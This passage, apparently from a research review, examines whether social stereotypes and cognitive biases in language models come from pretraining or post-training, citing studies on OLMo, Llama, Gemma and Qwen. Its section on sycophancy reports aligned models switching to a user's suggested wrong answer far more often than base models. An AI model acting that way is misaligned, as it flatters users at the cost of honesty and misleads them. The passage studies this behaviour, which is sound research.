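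The results also depend on which base model is compared with the finished one. The OLMo 2 1B base model that the Allen Institute released was not the one it had used for post-training, and its weights had a similarity of almost zero with those of the finished model. Yahia and colleagues noticed this and instead used the last mid-training checkpoint, where the similarity was 0.995. Someone who swapped activations between the two official models could easily have concluded that post-training had changed the network completely.

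A larger difficulty is that these stereotypes hardly changed in the models' outputs. The strong claim concerns cases where a model stops expressing a stereotype but still represents it. Here the model still expressed the stereotype, so we would expect the representation to be intact. A better test would start with a stereotype that post-training had suppressed, then check whether the base model's activations could bring it back. The result also doesn't cover every representation of a group, since Sun and colleagues found signs that the aligned Llama 3 encodes *black* less as a race and more as a colour.

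### Bias neurons in Olmo 3

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for neurons that contribute to stereotyped answers. They gave three aligned models prompts such as "[___] are always too sensitive about things" and measured the gap between the probabilities of *women* and *men*. For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the gap. They called the 500 neurons with the largest effects "bias neurons".

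Switching these neurons off reduced a bias score on BBQ, the set of questions about social groups, by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 26% in Olmo 3 7B and 22% in Gemma 3 4B. In Llama, it also cut accuracy on general knowledge questions from 53% to 43%. Damage to the model could explain some of Llama's drop in bias score, because a model that picks answers at random also has a score near zero.

Most of the bias neurons were in the last layers. Gamboa and colleagues repeated the search on eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found almost the same distribution across layers each time. They infer that the model mostly learned how to encode bias during pretraining.

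The checkpoints alone can't support that inference, because the comparison includes no base model. The paper labels the checkpoints only by step, from 100 to 400, and doesn't name the training stage. The last one is the finished model, so the series probably covers only the final stage. If so, the first checkpoint would already include any changes from earlier stages of post-training.

Two checkpoints could also have similar distributions of bias neurons across layers without having the same neurons. In the study's Llama results, the bias neurons for English and for Chinese were both concentrated in the last layers, but the two sets shared only 31% of their members. The same overlap measure would show whether Olmo 3 kept its bias neurons from one checkpoint to the next.

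### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Following one model through training can't separate the influence of pretraining from that of the fine-tuning data. To separate them, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, three times per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked the model how much it would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%.

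Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models fine-tuned on the same data, which is evidence against the fine-tuning data determining the biases. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

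Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 still indicates only a loose grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so some of the resemblance may not come from the pretraining text.

Fine-tuning also had large effects. On a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero. After each was fine-tuned on its original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most models still moved in the direction typical of their base model. Pretraining therefore seems to have influenced how the models responded to fine-tuning on this test, even though the base models showed almost no bias.

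These runs used only SFT, so a KL penalty can't have preserved the influence of pretraining. The biases were mostly reasoning errors, but they also included stereotyping.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had models write stories about invented people with a given occupation and level of education. When the prompt left out the person's gender, post-trained models wrote about women more often across occupations, but the base model's occupational stereotypes remained.

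The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective can produce this pattern. Suppose a base model writes 80% of nurses and 10% of mechanics as women, and training adds 1 to the log-odds that a worker is a woman, in every occupation. The shares rise to 92% and 23%, but the odds that a nurse is a woman are still 36 times the odds for a mechanic. A benchmark would therefore show a large change if it counted women, but none if it compared the odds between occupations.

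Post-training affected stories about men and women differently when the prompt stated the person's gender. This difference largely disappeared when the prompt left the gender to the model, and occupation then accounted for most of the variation in style and wording.

### Sycophancy as a counterexample

Post-training can change a model's internals much more than these stereotype studies suggest. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared five base models with their aligned versions, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. In the simplest case, the user says "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" when C is wrong. Other cues included irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply by the model. They counted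 an answer as flipped if the model was right without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

The aligned Llama 3.1 8B flipped on about 5,950 questions, while its base model flipped on 11. In three other pairs, the base model flipped at most 4% as often as the aligned one. Only Qwen2.5's base model flipped more often than its aligned version. This may be partly because its pretraining data included text written by earlier aligned models.

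For each cue, the researchers found a direction in the aligned model's activations that separated the answers the cue flipped from those it didn't. Subtracting this direction corrected between 7% and 20% of the flipped answers, while subtracting a random direction corrected fewer than 5%. The direction therefore affects which answer the model gives.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same distinction in the base models by giving them the same prompts and training probes to predict which questions had flipped the aligned model. The table shows the average AUC for four model families, excluding Qwen. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The middle column is a control that shows how much of the base model's result could come from the questions alone.

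| Cue | Base model | Base model, cue removed | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Five other cues, average | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The base models carried little information about most of the cues, but they did contain a signal for a user's suggestion. Post-training seems to have strengthened that signal rather than created it. The directions in the base and aligned models were almost unrelated, with average cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.10. This test may underestimate the information in the base models, because it measures only a distinction defined by another model's mistakes. The probe could miss a cue that influenced a base model on different questions.

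In OLMo 2 7B, the largest change came during SFT, which precedes DPO and reinforcement learning and has no KL penalty. The share of flipped answers rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, and the SFT model's directions closely resembled those of the finished model.

The overall stereotype score of the 1B version of OLMo 2 hardly changed through the same main stages. Post-training evidently can reshape representations when its data reward a new behaviour, such as paying close attention to what a user says. The stability of stereotypes is therefore better evidence of what the data rewarded than of how much post-training can change representations.

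### Small models and bare sentences

Yahia and colleagues traced activations only in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured stereotype scores in OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion and found a similar early rise and plateau, but those scores don't show how the larger models' activations changed. Sun and colleagues linked larger size to stronger safeguards in Llama 3, so tracing might give different results in a larger model.

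The sentences were also bare text, with no user question and none of the markers that prompt a chat model's reply. Post-training teaches a model how to behave in conversations, so the model could learn to reject a stereotype when a user asks about it and still give the same probabilities as before to a sentence like one from a web page. The tracing would have to be repeated on chat prompts to find out whether the same activations matter there.

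Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a question-answering test, but the smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters. A model that nearly always answers "A" gets a bias score close to zero, because the stereotyped answer is "A" only about a third of the time. These letter preferences persisted after post-training, so the low scores aren't evidence that the models were unbiased.

Probes wouldn't easily settle the matter either. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show that sentences with explicit group words make the probe's task too easy. The best possible AUC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $s$ is the distance between two groups' activations relative to the spread within each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In six open models, they measured distances between about 8 and 40. If post-training halved a distance of 8, the AUC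 would fall only from 1.000 to 0.998, so a probe could work almost as well after a large change as before it. With subtler text, a probe may do badly only because there is too little data.

None of these studies varied the strength of the KL penalty (beta). Researchers could do so with the public OLMo 2 checkpoints and tracing code if they also had preference pairs that reject stereotypes.
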